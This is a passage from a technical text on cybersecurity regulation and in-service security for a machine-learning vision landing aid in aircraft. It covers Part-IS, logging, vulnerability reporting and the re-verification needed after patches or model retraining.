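Certification covers one version of the aircraft against the threats known at the time. After certification, the people who design the aircraft, load its software and maintain it have their own security duties.

In Europe, most of these come from Part-IS, which consists of two regulations. According to EASA, Regulation 2022/1645 has applied since 16 October 2025 and Regulation 2023/203 since 22 February 2026. The first covers design and production organisations, among others, and the second covers airlines and maintenance companies. Jones Day's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity* explains that these organisations must run an information security management system, a formal way to find, treat and review security risks, with aviation safety as its aim.

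For the landing aid, the developer's management system would cover the image store, the build machines and the signing server, while the airline's would cover its file server and data loaders. The labelling contractor may not hold an aviation approval, so the developer has to impose security requirements by contract. Part-IS can make tampering with the training data harder, but it doesn't show that the data are clean, so an authority could still need the dataset audit even if it found the developer's management system excellent.

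The supporting standards are coming out later than the regulations. Both regulations have already taken effect, but EUROCAE plans to publish a standard on these management systems in early 2027. Airlines at the December meeting also said they had trouble securing ground equipment, some of which has weak access controls or no longer receives security fixes. The landing aid's data loader could easily be such a device.

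DO-355A, known in Europe as ED-204A, gives guidance on keeping aircraft secure in service. According to the minutes, the FAA expects a completed DO-355A checklist with an airline's first submission of its security programme, whereas EASA treats the document as a collection of measures that an airline applies only if the aircraft's manufacturer asks for them. The landing aid's manufacturer should therefore write every necessary measure into its instructions, such as checking the reported model version after replacing a vision computer. Otherwise, a European airline might have no reason to apply them. EUROCAE expects a revised edition in 2027, with clearer responsibilities.

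### Logs and reports of weaknesses

Issue 2 requires applicants to decide, before approval, what data to record and which values would show that a design assumption no longer holds. The FAA's proposed security rule does not mention logging, but according to the minutes, the accompanying guidance, AC 20-200, will.

Saving all 3,600 images from a three-minute approach, at 250,000 bytes each, would take 900 megabytes. The aid's height, the altimeter's height and the alarm status need perhaps 100 bytes per image, or 0.36 megabytes per approach. The aircraft could keep this data for every approach and save images only for the ten seconds around an alarm, which would add 50 megabytes per alarm. The monitor should write the main record, because an attacker who controls the vision program could falsify any entries that program writes. Logging also needs its own safety assessment, since a full disk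 or a burst of entries must not delay the monitor.

Suppose the team expects one alarm in 1,000 approaches, but the fleet reports 40 in 20,000 instead of 20. If alarms are independent, the chance of seeing at least 40 is less than one in 10,000, so the team should investigate. The cause may well be harmless, such as glare at one airport or a loose camera mount. But engineers can't detect an attack that stays below the monitor's limit from the logs unless they also look for small, steady differences between the two heights.

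Reports will also come from outside the organisation. Part-IS requires organisations to report security incidents and vulnerabilities that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, normally within 72 hours of learning of them. In that time, the developers can probably find out whether an attacker could reach the weakness and which aircraft have it, but they almost certainly can't retrain and test a new model.

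A model may still be acceptable after a new harmful input is discovered. Draft 7 of ED-324 allows a qualified model to have open problem reports, which document known defects. The security team should recalculate the protection score to account for the discovery. If someone publishes a panel design that works against the aid, preparation becomes much easier for every later attacker, and a previously acceptable score may fall below the limit.

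### Quick patches and slow verification

A change-impact analysis determines which evidence is still valid after a change and which tests the team must repeat. For the landing aid, this depends mainly on whether the change affects what the network receives or calculates.

| Change | Evidence that can remain | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a stolen signing key | Model and most software evidence | Re-sign the files; test that loaders and aircraft reject the old key |
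| Fix the package reader | Model evidence, if the weights and preprocessing are unchanged | Reader tests, fuzzing and start-up checks |
| Patch a preprocessing library | Model evidence only where the network's inputs stay identical | Comparison on the target computer, timing and tests of the patched cases |
| Change the monitor's limit | Evidence about the model alone | False alarms, detection, recovery and safety assessment |
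| Retrain the model | Evidence for unchanged conventional software | Data audit, accuracy, attacks, backdoor search, conversion and monitor settings |

The team needs to test the library patch on the malicious input and others like it, as well as on the ordinary test images. Identical results on the ordinary images are reassuring, but they don't show whether the patch changed the program's behaviour for the malicious input, as a security patch must.

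Retraining a model can also make unchanged parts of the system less reliable. The height monitor's limit of 5.85 metres is based on a standard deviation of 1.5 metres in the difference between the aid and the altimeter. If a new model raises this to 2 metres, false alarms increase from one to about 34 per 10,000 images, and the share of 10-metre errors that the monitor misses rises from 0.3% to 1.9%. This can happen even if the new model is more accurate on average.

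Security and safety practice conflict over how quickly to fix a known weakness. Security engineers want to fix it within days, before attackers use it, but safety engineers don't want to install an inadequately tested change on every aircraft in the fleet. Repeating the landing aid's simulated approaches would take about six days, before any data audit, flight test or review by the authority. Skipping those steps could replace a weakness that an attacker has to exploit with an error that occurs on ordinary approaches.

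Fast retraining also achieves less than a normal software patch, which can remove a bug completely. A network retrained to ignore one deceptive panel may still be fooled by another, and an attacker with a copy of the new model can start searching for one at once. It is usually better to contain the problem first, by switching off the aid, closing a port or barring the aid from the affected runways, and then take the time to correct it properly. This is easy with the advisory version because crews can fly without it. An airline that depends on the autopilot version at airports without an ILS would lose flights, and its managers would press for a quicker fix.

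The developers can save time by agreeing the table of changes with the authority during certification. Europe's Part 21 rules divide design changes into minor ones, which an approved design organisation can usually approve itself, and major ones, which generally need EASA's approval. EASA acknowledges in Issue 2 that it may need new criteria for changes to AI. Until it has them, it is safest to assume that any change to the weights is major.

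EASA has also not yet clarified which AI-related records a manufacturer must keep. A team that retrains the model in 15 years will need the images, labels, training code and exact tool versions. A million images at 250,000 bytes each fill only 250 gigabytes, so they are cheap to store. Keeping a working copy of the old training software is harder, and without it the team can't tell whether a difference in the retrained model comes from the new data or the new tools.

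The Bombardier order of February 2026 shows how an authority can contain a security problem in aircraft already in service. The FAA required locks on network interfaces through an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order, without waiting for a confirmed attack on avionics. The locks don't change the aircraft's software, so nobody has to verify it again. But they don't stop a technician who has the key, or malicious files that arrive by another route.

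A similar directive for the landing aid could require airlines to lock the vision computer's maintenance port. If the weakness were in the model itself, locking the port would not help, and the directive would have to restrict or disable the aid until the manufacturer had an approved replacement.
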